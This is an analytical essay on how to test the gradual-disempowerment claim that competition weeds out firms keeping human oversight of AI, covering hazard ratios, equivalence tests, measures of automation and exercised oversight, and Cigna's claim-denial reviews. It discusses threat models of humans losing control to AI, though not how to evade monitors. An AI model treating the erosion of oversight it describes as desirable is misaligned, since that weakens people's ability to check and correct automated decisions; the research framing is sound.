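# Testing whether more automated organizations outlive those that keep human oversight

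## The claim about competition and what would count against it

Automation is the transfer of tasks or decisions from people to machines. Firms have automated physical work for more than two centuries, and many now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide which loan applicants to accept, what price to charge, or which invoices look fraudulent. Many of these firms keep human oversight, meaning that some people can check the machine's output, change it, or switch the machine off. Oversight costs money because the checkers draw salaries and decisions are delayed while they wait for review, but it also catches errors that would otherwise reach customers or courts.

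Some writers on the risks of AI think the costs of oversight will outweigh its benefits, so competition will gradually remove organizations that insist on strict oversight and leave the economy to those that let machines decide. They worry about who controls society, but their claim depends on which firms prosper and which fail. Governments and credit agencies keep records of that, so data on real firms could contradict the claim. But as of October 2026, no known study measures both the oversight that people actually perform and whether their firms survive. Researchers have studied how firms fare after adopting new technology, but those results bear on oversight only indirectly.

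### Where the claim comes from

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. Part of the argument is that as AI systems get better at business decisions, firms come under pressure to hand those decisions over, and a firm that keeps strict human oversight becomes uncompetitive.

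Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a similar process in more detail, in a scenario he labels hypothetical and speculative. Human overseers begin by checking AI output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the firm drops the checks to save effort. Later it gives the AI open-ended goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. If AIs are highly skilled at this work, Hendrycks writes, companies that resist "will simply be outcompeted", and those that go along will expand their influence. This prediction depends on the AIs' skill, so any test would need to take that into account. In the version in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), nobody sets out to surrender authority, but a firm that declines to replace human managers with AI ones "courts immediate economic disadvantage".

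The argument in these passages rests on incentives. The historical evidence Hendrycks gives is about the design of AI systems. Developers moved from rule-based programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which engineers could inspect line by line, to deep learning, which performs better but which nobody fully understands. He grants that developers have some economic incentive to make models safer, but says the desire for performance has outweighed it. That may be right about what laboratories build, but it doesn't show that any firm lost business because its staff checked a system too closely.

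### Failing and shrinking

"Outcompeted" can mean two things in a company register. A firm may disappear, or it may carry on and get smaller.

Exit is the end of an organization as an operating unit, through closure, bankruptcy or absorption into another firm. Researchers should record each type separately, because a start-up that a rival buys for a high price and one that runs out of cash both disappear from the register, but only the second has failed. The hazard is the probability that an organization exits in a period, given that it has survived until then. If 200 insurers are trading in January and 10 exit during the year, the hazard is 10/200, or 5%. If 19 of the remaining 190 exit the next year, the hazard for that year is 19/190, or 10%. The hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. If insurers with heavy oversight have a yearly hazard of 6% and those with light oversight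 have one of 4%, the ratio is 1.5.

The test includes market share, a firm's sales as a fraction of its industry's sales, because a firm can survive for decades while its share falls from 20% to 2%. If the lost sales all went to firms without oversight, Kulveit and Hendrycks would be largely right even if no firm had gone bankrupt.

### The case against

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the mechanism most directly, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect market forces to push towards more human control, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI systems, much as factory staff today monitor assembly lines and run quality checks. They admit that firms will constantly be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end. But doing so makes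 the system harder to follow and raises the risk of accidents, and they think that risk will restrain firms.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede to the other side that if a person has to approve every action an AI system takes, most of the benefit of automation is lost, and the arrangement either decays into rubber-stamping or loses to a less safe competitor. They regard this as one extreme form of oversight among many. Staff can audit a system periodically, or monitor it live and step in when it strays. Engineers can build circuit breakers that halt operations at a preset threshold, and they can limit what the system has access to. The two sides more or less agree about approval of every decision but disagree about auditing and monitoring, so a study that combines every form of oversight into a single score would miss the disagreement.

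For evidence from real firms, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and the best safety outcomes. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for a lax safety culture. Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and it is not yet clear how much its attitude to safety will harm it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the link between safety and success is causal, and the loss of the licence makes that believable for Cruise. Still, four firms are a very small sample, and "safety culture" covers much more than whether people check automated decisions. A regulator, rather than customers, also did some of the selecting.

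The opposite happened in social media, where TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, regulators were slow, and no company suffered much in the market. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the contrast by how easily people can trace a harm to a product. People can trace a crash to the car maker at once, but researchers still argue over what a content feed does to its users. The essay also lists older industries, including meatpacking, mining and steamboats, in which firms competed by cutting safety because workers and customers bore the consequences. They stopped once regulation made the firms bear those consequences themselves. If this explanation is right, the claim about oversight could be true in some industries and false in others.

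In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich challenge Hendrycks's use of evolution. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, because AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. But they argue that people with foresight choose which systems spread, as breeders do with dogs, so competition favours whatever those people want. Airlines competed hard and flying became much safer, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

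Boudry and Friederich argue that competition improves safety provided that consumer preferences, strict regulation and liability law shape the competitive pressure. They add that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses that regulators will struggle to list the ways it can fail, and because its workings are opaque even to its makers. Their argument is mainly about selfishness in AI systems, which bears only indirectly on how many auditors a bank employs. Their Pan Am example fits the question about firms, since poor checking helped to end the company, but it is a single case and the checks were on baggage.

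Other replies mostly do not challenge the firm-level mechanism. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, questions how strong the pressure to compete is compared with people's self-interested reasons for staying in control. It argues that governments can regulate companies and that the big AI companies are few enough to coordinate. But it also says that an owner could compete by letting AIs make as much money as possible without oversight, and keep the money. In that case, oversight might well disappear from firms that people still own. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) expects decentralized AI with plenty of checks and balances and sees no real argument that AIs would collude against humans. Data on firm failure couldn't settle these disputes, because they are about what happens to humanity once firms have changed.

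### Automating heavily and checking heavily

Much of the research that looks relevant here is about automation alone. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), for example, presents an economic model in which competing firms automate more than would be best for them jointly, even though each can see that displaced workers earn less and therefore spend less. The model covers how much work firms give to machines, but it does not include whether anyone audits the machines.

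Automation degree is the share of an organization's tasks or decisions that machines carry out. Human oversight is people's ability to check, change or stop what an automated system does, and their practice of doing so. The claim concerns exercised oversight, meaning the checks people actually perform, not those that exist only in a policy document. A firm can be high on both automation and oversight, low on both, or high on only one. The table shows the four combinations for lenders in two imaginary industries, A and B, with an invented yearly hazard of exit for each.

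| | Heavy exercised oversight | Light exercised oversight |
|---|---|---|
| High automation | A model decides every loan application. Staff audit a sample each week, reverse bad decisions and can suspend the model. Hazard: 4% in A, 6% in B. | The same model decides every application and nobody looks at its decisions. Hazard: 6% in A, 4% in B. |
| Low automation | Loan officers decide most applications. Software scores the smallest loans and an officer checks each score. Hazard: 8% in A, 12% in B. | Loan officers decide most applications. Software approves or refuses the smallest loans unchecked. Hazard: 12% in A, 8% in B. |

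With 400 lenders in each high-automation cell and 200 in each low-automation cell, 40 of the 800 highly automated lenders in industry A exit in a year (5%), as do 40 of the 400 less automated ones (10%). The hazard ratio is 0.5 in favour of automation. Industry B has the same totals and the same ratio. An investigator who recorded only automation would get the same result in both industries, and might report each time that automated firms outlive those that keep people in charge. But in industry A heavy oversight cuts the hazard by a third at either level of automation, while in industry B it raises the hazard by half. A survival advantage for automation is compatible with both effects, so it doesn't support the claim.

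Leaving automation out of the comparison can also mislead. Suppose industry B's hazards stay the same, but 700 of the 800 highly automated lenders have heavy oversight and only 100 of the 400 less automated ones do. If the lenders are grouped only by oversight, 54 of 800 exit in the heavy group (6.75%) and 28 of 400 in the light group (7%). Heavy oversight raises the hazard by half for every kind of lender, but it appears to make no difference in these totals because most of the firms with heavy oversight are also highly automated, which lowers their hazard.

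### Oversight can disappear without any failures

Imagine 100 firms that all audit their AI systems. Each year ten of them stop auditing. After ten years none of them audits its AI systems, and all 100 are still in business.

Economists distinguish between-firm selection, in which an industry's average changes because some firms grow and others shrink or exit, from within-firm change, in which continuing firms alter their own practices. They can calculate how much of an observed change comes from each. The claim about competition appears to be about selection, but Hendrycks describes both processes without separating them. Companies that resist automation lose out through selection, while the firm that drops its checks after a year without problems is changing its own practices, as are the corporations that, later in his scenario, copy more capable AI designs from their rivals.

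Boudry and Friederich treat copying between companies as a reason to doubt that natural selection governs AI development. When companies freely copy features from each other's products, lines of descent mix and selection has less to act on. This seems correct as a point about evolution, but it offers little reassurance to someone who worries about oversight, because companies could abandon oversight by imitating each other faster than competition would bankrupt those that keep it.

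If firms with heavy oversight survive as well as the rest, that would count against the claim that competition reduces oversight by eliminating those firms. It would leave open whether oversight is declining, because surviving firms can also drop it. The two processes interact. A manager who sees a rival gaining ground may drop the checks long before the firm is in danger. The firms that still have heavy oversight a few years later are then disproportionately those that could sustain it, so their good survival record understates the pressure on other firms. A study should therefore record changes of practice in continuing firms as well as exits.

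### A statement that data could contradict

With these distinctions in place, the claim can take a form that specifies what to measure and whom to compare:

The claim is that, among equally automated firms in a named industry over a named period, those where people exercise more oversight have a higher hazard of exit and gain less market share than those where people exercise less.

The claim needs to name an industry, because self-driving cars and social media seem to differ so much, and a period, because oversight may improve survival only in rare bad years. Suppose that in ordinary years 5% of lenders with heavy oversight exit, compared with 4% of lenders with light oversight, since checking is expensive. Each year there is a 5% chance that a widely used model goes badly wrong, and in such a year 5% of the heavy group and 30% of the light group exit. Over twenty years with one bad year,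 the average yearly hazard is 5.0% with heavy oversight and 5.3% with light, so the hazard ratio of heavy to light is about 0.94. Without the bad year, the ratio is 1.25. A ten-year study has about a 60% chance of including no bad year, in which case researchers would conclude that oversight harms survival.

A defender of the claim could fairly object to holding automation fixed. A firm that requires human approval of every decision will probably automate less, and this slower automation may be the main way oversight hurts it. Comparing only firms with equal automation excludes that effect and measures only the harms and benefits of the checking itself. It seems best to report both estimates, one with automation held fixed and one that lets it vary with oversight. The second is harder to get right because firms choose how much to automate for reasons that also affect their survival.

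There are three competing predictions. If Kulveit and Hendrycks are right, the hazard ratio of heavy to light oversight is above 1 and firms with heavy oversight lose market share, because their rivals use the wages and time they save to cut prices or speed up service.

Alternatively, oversight could make too little difference to matter, in which case the ratio is close to 1 and shares grow at about the same rate. The cost of checking could matter little compared with rent, debt and demand, or the checks could prevent about as much loss as they cost. The same result could also appear if a law forces every firm to the same level of oversight, but then the researcher has no variation in oversight to compare and learns nothing about the claim.

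If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about auditing and monitoring, the ratio is below 1 and firms with heavy oversight gain market share, especially where people can quickly trace a failure to the firm responsible. The causes of exit would help distinguish their view from that of Kulveit and Hendrycks. Firms that fail for lack of oversight should tend to do so after an accident, a fine or a lawsuit, while firms that fail from too much oversight should decline slowly, with thin margins and customers leaving for cheaper competitors.

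### How small an effect still matters

Many studies of this kind will find no statistically significant difference, often only because their samples are small. Readers may mistake such a result for disproof of the claim.

The remedy starts with deciding, before anyone looks at the data, how large an effect must be to matter. Statisticians call this the smallest effect size of interest. For a claim about elimination, a sensible way to choose it is to calculate how quickly a given difference in hazard would reduce the share of firms with heavy oversight. Suppose the two kinds of firm start in equal numbers, no firm enters or changes its practice, and the yearly hazard is 8% for light oversight and 10% for heavy, a ratio of 1.25. After ten years about 35% of the heavy group and 43% of the light group remain, so firms with heavy oversight have gone from 50% of the industry to about 45%, too small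 a drop to count as elimination. With a ratio of 2, a hazard of 16% against 8%, they fall to about 29%, a much larger decline. A researcher might reasonably set the threshold at 1.25 on these grounds, and at its reciprocal, 0.80, for a benefit. Someone concerned with a fifty-year horizon should choose a threshold closer to 1. Growth in market share needs its own threshold, chosen the same way.

In an equivalence test, the researcher starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter, instead of assuming no effect as in an ordinary test. The researcher must then reject both a hazard ratio of 1.25 or more and a ratio of 0.80 or less, using a separate test for each. If each test uses the usual 5% error rate, rejecting both is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval for the hazard ratio lies entirely between 0.80 and 1.25.

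The width of that interval depends mainly on the number of exits, and much less on the number of firms. With $d_1$ exits in one group and $d_2$ in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d_1}+\frac{1}{d_2}}$$

Suppose a study estimates a ratio of 1.05 from 20 exits in each group. The standard error is about 0.32, and the 90% interval runs from 0.62 to 1.77. This result is "not significant", and it counts neither for nor against the claim, because it is compatible with oversight preventing more than a third of failures or causing three-quarters more. With 400 exits in each group, the same estimate would have an interval from about 0.94 to 1.18. That interval is inside both thresholds, so the result would be evidence that oversight did not threaten survival in that industry and period.

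If the true ratio is exactly 1, a researcher needs about 344 exits in each group for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. If about 5% of firms exit each year, that takes roughly 6,900 firm-years per group, where a firm-year is one firm observed for one year. Few industries have enough firms with known oversight practices to supply that much data.

An interval can also lie wholly above 1 and still inside the thresholds, say from 1.03 to 1.15. Oversight then puts firms at a detectable disadvantage, but one too small to remove them within a decade. Kulveit and Hendrycks would be right that competition works against oversight but wrong, at least for that period, that it eliminates the firms that keep it.

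### The penalty should grow as AI improves

Anyone defending the claim can answer a null result from past data by saying that the AI was not good enough yet. The reply is legitimate because the claim is about increasingly capable systems, and Hendrycks makes his prediction conditional on AIs that are highly skilled at the work. But unless someone specifies how skilled the AIs must be, defenders can always give this reply, and no evidence could count against the claim.

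The way out is to predict a trend. Let $C$ be how well the available AI performs an industry's own tasks relative to trained staff, with zero meaning that the two are equal, and let $HR$ be the hazard ratio of heavy to light oversight at the same automation degree. In the simplest form,

$$\ln HR = a + bC$$

where $a$ is the penalty on oversight when machine and staff are equally good and $b$ is how much the penalty changes as the machine improves. If the claim is right, $b$ is positive. A ratio of 0.8 where AI lags behind staff, 1.0 where it matches them and 1.25 where it is better would be stronger support than a flat 1.1 everywhere, even though oversight helps survival in a third of that picture. If $b$ is zero or negative over a wide range of capability, the claim is in trouble whatever today's average penalty may be. The reasoning of Narayanan and Kapoor points towards a low $b$, because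 a system with more to do can also do more damage when nobody is watching it.

The relationship between automation and survival may not be linear. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal analysis of companies that AI might run, argues that corporate boards and other human oversight stay essential as long as people are at least competitive at some tasks, including monitoring. After that, the need for directors' oversight erodes, which the analysis treats as "just a matter of time". The analysis offers no data, but its argument implies a threshold. AI could be much better than staff at pricing loans while people remained better at noticing pricing errors, and oversight would still be useful during that time. To test this version of the claim, a researcher should measure how well AI monitors separately from how well it does the work.

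A related dispute concerns how much warning a trend would give. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their view that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. If the reply is right, much more capable systems could be in wide use before firms that used weaker ones have had time to fail, so the estimated trend would lag behind events.

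Calendar time is a bad stand-in for AI capability because interest rates, regulation and demand also change from year to year and affect which firms fail. A better test compares tasks at which AI is strong with tasks at which it is weak within the same year, and specifies beforehand the level of capability at which the penalty should appear. Even then, a trend is harder to detect than an average effect. With 344 exits in each oversight group at each of two capability levels, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the hazard ratio is about 35% higher at the upper level than at the lower.

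## Measuring how automated an organization is

To compare firms with the same degree of automation, a researcher needs to know how much of each firm's work machines do. The usual data sources don't give this figure directly. Some record presence, meaning whether a firm uses AI or robots. Others record intensity, such as dollars spent or messages sent. The claim that more automated organizations outlive those that keep human oversight depends on delegation, the share of decisions that take effect without a person approving them first. Delegation is the hardest of the three to find data on.

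If staff audit a decision a week after it is made, the decision still counts as delegated, and the audit counts as oversight. But a firm whose staff must approve every decision beforehand scores low on automation because of how the measure is defined.

### What managers report

Executive surveys produce the highest adoption figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives ticked the AI technologies their firm was using, and 69% of firms used at least one. Text generation with large language models was the most common, at 41%. Most respondents were chief executives or senior finance managers, recruited with help from central banks in three of the countries, so they should at least know whether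 their firm uses AI.

The same executives used AI themselves for only about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% did not use it at all. More than 90% said that AI had not changed their firm's employment over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee. The 1.5 hours covers only the executives' own use, although US employees reported a similar average of about 1.8 hours. Firms that report no effect may still have delegated decisions to AI, since a lender can let software refuse applications without laying anyone off. Still, if 69% of firms use AI and about nine in ten firms notice no difference, many users must be doing very little with it. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that their adoption figure doesn't measure how intensively firms use AI.

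A yes-or-no measure of AI use can hide a large effect. Suppose 1,000 firms say they use AI, but only 100 of them delegate decisions to it. Suppose also that the yearly hazard of exit is 10% for those 100 firms and 5% for all others, with or without AI. The AI users then have an average hazard of 5.5%, which is 1.1 times the hazard of non-users. A researcher who treats only hazard ratios of at least 1.25 as important would conclude, given a large enough sample, that automation makes no important difference, even though delegation doubles the hazard.

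Official surveys cover many more small firms and find much less AI use. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million employers of all sizes. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the survey's figure for the end of 2025, 18% of firms, with 78% from the American executive survey that Yotzov and colleagues also use. The 78% is weighted by employment, so it estimates the share of the labour force working at firms with AI, which is higher than the share of firms because large firms adopt more. Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis are the main reason for the gap, but they can't be the whole reason, because weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure only to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Other possible reasons Allen gives include the wording of the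 questions, how much the respondent knows, and pressure on executives to say they use AI.

Changes in survey wording can make firms appear to adopt AI later than they did. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". Reported use in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points between the old series and the new one, an increase of 159%. A study that dated each firm's adoption from its first "yes" would show many manufacturers adopting AI when the question changed, and any rise in bankruptcies the following year would appear to result from that adoption.

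The Census Bureau has also started to ask firms how extensively they use AI. Grundy and Breaux (2026), in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, describe a supplement that covers 15 business functions, from finance to customer service. About 117,000 businesses answered it, a response rate of around 10%. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 57% of firms with AI use it in three functions or fewer, and two-thirds use it only to help workers with existing tasks. Among firms that have replaced some tasks with AI, 71% have replaced only a small number.

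The question about replaced tasks is the closest that official data come to measuring delegation. But a firm can replace a clerk's task with software and still have a supervisor approve each result, or delegate to software a task that no employee ever did. It is also hard to link answers to survival, because the Census Bureau publishes results by sector, state and size class. Researchers would need access to the confidential records to find out whether a particular respondent later closed.

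### Spending and usage records

Payment records don't depend on what managers count as AI. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked payments through Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, to employment histories that Revelio Labs builds from public online profiles. All three work for Ramp or Revelio Labs. Their sample has 21,559 US firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it paid AI vendors at least $100 a month for three consecutive months, and they date adoption from the first of those months. This rule excludes one-off experiments, but it doesn't adjust for firm size, so a firm of five has to spend $20 per worker each month to qualify, while a firm of 1,000 has to spend only ten cents.

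They therefore also measure intensity:

$$\text{intensity} = \frac{\text{AI spending in the first three months after adoption}}{3 \times \text{headcount in the month before adoption}}$$

The top third of adopters on this measure count as heavy spenders and the rest as light spenders. Heavy spenders averaged $33.67 per employee per month and light spenders $2.78. Kharazian and colleagues compared each group's headcount with that of firms in the same spending group that adopted later. Over the two years after adoption, headcount at heavy spenders was about 10% higher than in the comparison firms. At light spenders the difference was −0.6%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An average weighted by the number of firms (3,969 light and 1,664 heavy spenders) would be about 2.6%, which would hide the difference between the two groups.

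The 10% figure is an association, and the evidence for it is not very secure. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, the heavy spenders already differed significantly from their comparison group. When Kharazian and colleagues split the sample by sector, the result was statistically significant only in Information, which includes many software and internet firms. The figure also measures headcount growth rather than survival. The sample is poorly suited to studying survival because a firm drops out in any month when its total spending through Ramp falls below $5,000 or its headcount falls below five. A firm heading for bankruptcy could therefore disappear from the data well before it closes.

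Spending also misses free tools, systems a firm builds itself, and bills it pays some other way. It is a weak direct measure of delegation, although Kharazian and colleagues chose spending per employee partly because it correlated with the use of coding agents and direct connections to AI models, both more complex than a chat subscription.

Vendors' usage logs show what employees do with a subscription. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies organizations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, between January 2024 and March 2026. The researchers are OpenAI staff or paid contractors. They have weekly counts of each organization's messages, active users and output tokens (the fragments of text that the model generates). They study different kinds of worker in a sample of 1,764 organizations and 17.4 million messages, and sort messages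 by task in a sample of 973 organizations. The most common tasks are writing, technical work and communication.

Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew roughly fourfold among organizations that had already adopted by June 2025, but a yes-or-no measure of adoption would show no change in them. For listed companies, Chatterji and colleagues use four measures of intensity: messages per employee, weekly active users per employee, output tokens per employee, and messages per active user. Two firms can match on one measure and differ on another. For example, a firm where everyone sends two messages a week may have the same total as one where a few analysts send hundreds.

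These logs exclude personal accounts and OpenAI's API, which lets a firm's own software call a model. Leaving out the API is a serious gap for a study of delegation, because a person typically reads a chat answer before acting on it, whereas a program that sends invoices to a model through the API can pay or reject them without anyone checking. A firm that moved its invoice checking from chat to such a program would appear in the logs to be using less AI. Chatterji and colleagues point out that a company that doesn't subscribe may be using a rival's product.

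Firm size complicates these measures. Chatterji and colleagues find that larger listed companies are more likely to adopt but use the product less per employee, and the Ramp data show a similar pattern. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) also find it in a survey of 734 finance executives, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, and call adoption "widespread but shallow". Median expected AI spending for 2026 was $300,000 at firms with at least 500 workers and $12,500 at smaller firms, but expected spending per employee was $258 at the large firms and $357 at the small ones. Because small firms generally fail more often than large ones, a yes-or-no measure of adoption would tend to make AI look protective even if it had no effect on survival, while spending per worker would tend to make it look dangerous. Controlling for size helps, but stronger firms may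 also adopt first for reasons unrelated to size.

### Job advertisements, annual reports and robots

Researchers can use job postings and résumés to study years before offices could buy AI subscriptions. Kharazian and colleagues cite work by Acemoglu and others that treats job advertisements for AI skills as a sign of adoption, and work by Babina and others that measures the share of a firm's workers who list such skills on their résumés. Both measures indicate whether a firm has people who can build or run AI systems. They miss firms that buy a finished product and need no specialists to operate it, as many small lenders would. Researchers also score occupations by how many of their tasks AI could perform, but two firms with identical staff get the same score even if only one has bought any AI.

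Annual reports give a yearly record for every listed company. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, extracted the paragraphs containing AI-related keywords from the annual reports that 510 large US companies filed with the securities regulator from 2016 to 2025. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, use these paragraphs to score each company's AI use from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no evidence of current use, 2 means exploration, 3 means use in particular products or processes, 4 means use in production with stated financial expectations, and 5 means AI is at the core of strategy and financial performance. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5, 10% scored 4 and 18% scored 1. In 2022, 5% had scored 4 or 5. Technology companies made up two-thirds of the companies that scored 4 or 5 in 2025.

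Yu and colleagues checked their scores against other sources by industry. The scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the Census survey and 0.87 with Ramp's adoption figures for 2025. These results suggest that the scores capture which industries use more AI, but a survival study compares firms within an industry, which this check did not test. Two of their examples from 2024 suggest a problem with the scores for individual firms. The payments company Fiserv reported that it was using AI to reduce fraud, among other things, and scored 3. FedEx wrote about new opportunities for efficiency and about testing driverless vehicles and robotic sorting, and scored 4. Going by these passages, Fiserv may well have delegated more to AI than FedEx, despite its lower score.

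The scale has a more serious flaw for research on failure. Its top two scores require a company to connect AI with financial results, and companies that are doing well have more such results to report. Yu and colleagues find that technology companies scoring 5 had an average net profit margin of 17.4%, against 14.4% for those scoring 1, but some of that difference could come from how the scale defines a 5. The sample also has too few companies, and they are too successful, for a survival study, which may need hundreds of exits in each group.

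Robots are easier to track because firms buy them as equipment, with a date and a price. A welding robot also works without anyone approving each weld, so the number of robots per worker is a fairly good measure of how automated a factory's physical tasks are. But an insurer would score zero on this measure even if software settled every claim, and only 9% of the firms in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used robotics.

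### Applications within a firm

A bank might use a chat assistant to draft minutes, a purchased model to forecast demand for cash, and an in-house model to freeze accounts when it detects fraud. It is fairly easy to say how automated each system is, but hard to say how automated the whole bank is. Castellacci (2026) argues in *From the firm- to the application-level* that researchers should study the individual application, which he defines as a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose within an organization.

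Castellacci classifies AI applications in four ways. The use may be new only to the firm or new to its market, and the firm may have built the system or bought it. The objective may be efficiency, reaching customers, or the search for new knowledge. The technology may be analytical (predicting from structured data), perceptual (interpreting images, sound or sensor readings) or generative. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 types. Of the 44 firm-level studies he reviewed, only four recorded what the AI was for, and none distinguished uses new to the firm from uses new to the market. He suggests that mixing unlike applications helps explain why estimates of adoption and productivity vary so widely.

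The argument seems even stronger for oversight, because people check or switch off a particular system. A firm-wide average could combine close supervision of the minutes with no supervision of the frozen accounts. Castellacci treats autonomy as a way of deploying a technology, not as one of the 36 types, so a researcher would have to add a field for whether each output takes effect automatically, waits for approval, or only advises the person who decides.

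Collecting such data would take work. Castellacci illustrates his scheme with a US government inventory of 3,611 applications, of which only 1,140 had enough information to place on three of the four dimensions, even though agencies are required to report. He also uses a British register of tools in public bodies and a set of corporate cases that the World Economic Forum selected for demonstrated impact. These sources can't supply the data for a survival study, because public agencies rarely go bankrupt and the corporate cases were chosen for their success. They could serve as a model for a questionnaire to private firms.

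Since it is the firm that exits, the researcher must eventually combine the applications into one figure. If firm $i$ makes $n_{ik}$ decisions of type $k$ in a year, and machines make a share $d_{ik}$ of them without prior approval, then its automation degree is

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k n_{ik}\,d_{ik}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

The sum has to include decisions the firm makes without AI, with $d_{ik}=0$. Otherwise a firm that automates one small process completely would score 100%.

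### Three lenders in three different orders

Ashdown, Brook and Calder are hypothetical consumer lenders. Ashdown has given most of its departments AI assistants, but its loan officers still make nearly all the decisions. Brook is small and spends heavily on coding tools. Calder uses AI only for credit decisions, with a model it bought years ago and runs cheaply on its own servers.

| | Ashdown | Brook | Calder |
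|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Business functions with AI | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Workers | 400 | 50 | 200 |
| Yearly AI spending | $60,000 | $45,000 | $12,000 |
| AI spending per worker | $150 | $900 | $60 |
| Loan applications a year | 50,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Decided without prior approval | 2,500 | 12,000 | 72,000 |
| Share decided without prior approval | 5% | 30% | 90% |

A yes-or-no question can't distinguish how automated the three lenders are. Ranked from most to least automated, they are Ashdown, Brook and Calder by the number of functions that use AI. By spending per worker, the order is Brook, Ashdown, Calder, and by the share of loan decisions made without a person, it is Calder, Brook, Ashdown. If Calder went bankrupt, a researcher would record the failure of the least automated lender when counting functions, but of the most automated when counting loan decisions.

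Even the last row depends on whether we measure automation by the number of decisions or by their value. If Calder's officers keep the 8,000 largest applications, which account for 60% of the money requested, its automation degree is 90% by number and 40% by value. The number is more relevant to how much staff time reviews take, and the value is more relevant to how much money a faulty model could lose, so it makes sense to report both.

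### Choosing a measure

The researcher should choose a specific decision to study, such as approving a loan or paying an invoice, and measure the share of those decisions that take effect without a person's prior approval. This share should be defined the same way for every firm and year, and measured over a period before any of the exits under study. Determining whether a recorded approval involved any real checking also requires records of reviews and overrides.

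Many firms won't have these counts or won't release them. A researcher can then substitute spending or usage per worker, but only after getting decision counts from a subsample and confirming that the substitute ranks those firms in roughly the same order. Spending per worker would fail that check for the three lenders. A yes-or-no adoption variable is good enough for describing how quickly AI spreads, but a test of survival should not use it to measure how automated a firm is.

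## Measuring how much oversight people actually exercise

When a firm reports that people review its automated decisions, the evidence is usually a policy, a job title or a signature. Such evidence establishes nominal oversight, which exists in policy or on an organization chart whether or not anyone performs it. A firm can have plenty of nominal oversight and hardly any exercised oversight, which is the kind that the claim about competition concerns.

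Nominal oversight also takes much less effort than real oversight. A written review policy needs almost no upkeep, and it stays in the handbook after staff stop following it. Firms also have a reason to name a human reviewer, because customers and insurers expect one and the law in some fields requires one. The named reviewer may also get worse at the job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people keep the skill to catch a machine's errors by doing the work themselves, which they stop doing once the machine takes over. A lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them still has the same title but may no longer notice a missing clause.

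### Review times at a health insurer

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PXDX, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether a patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, one of its own doctors signs the denial. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (March 2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

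Cigna disputes this account. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PXDX as simple software, not AI. It said it uses the software for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has received them. In a longer reply, Cigna said that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process, and that medical directors review those where the codes don't match. Policyholders have sued. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before they approve a denial.

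The judge let part of the lawsuit against Cigna go ahead in 2025. Some health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the judge rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He was deciding only whether the plaintiffs had a plausible case. When the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) was filed in August, the two sides still had witnesses to question, so how closely the doctors looked at the claims remains in dispute.

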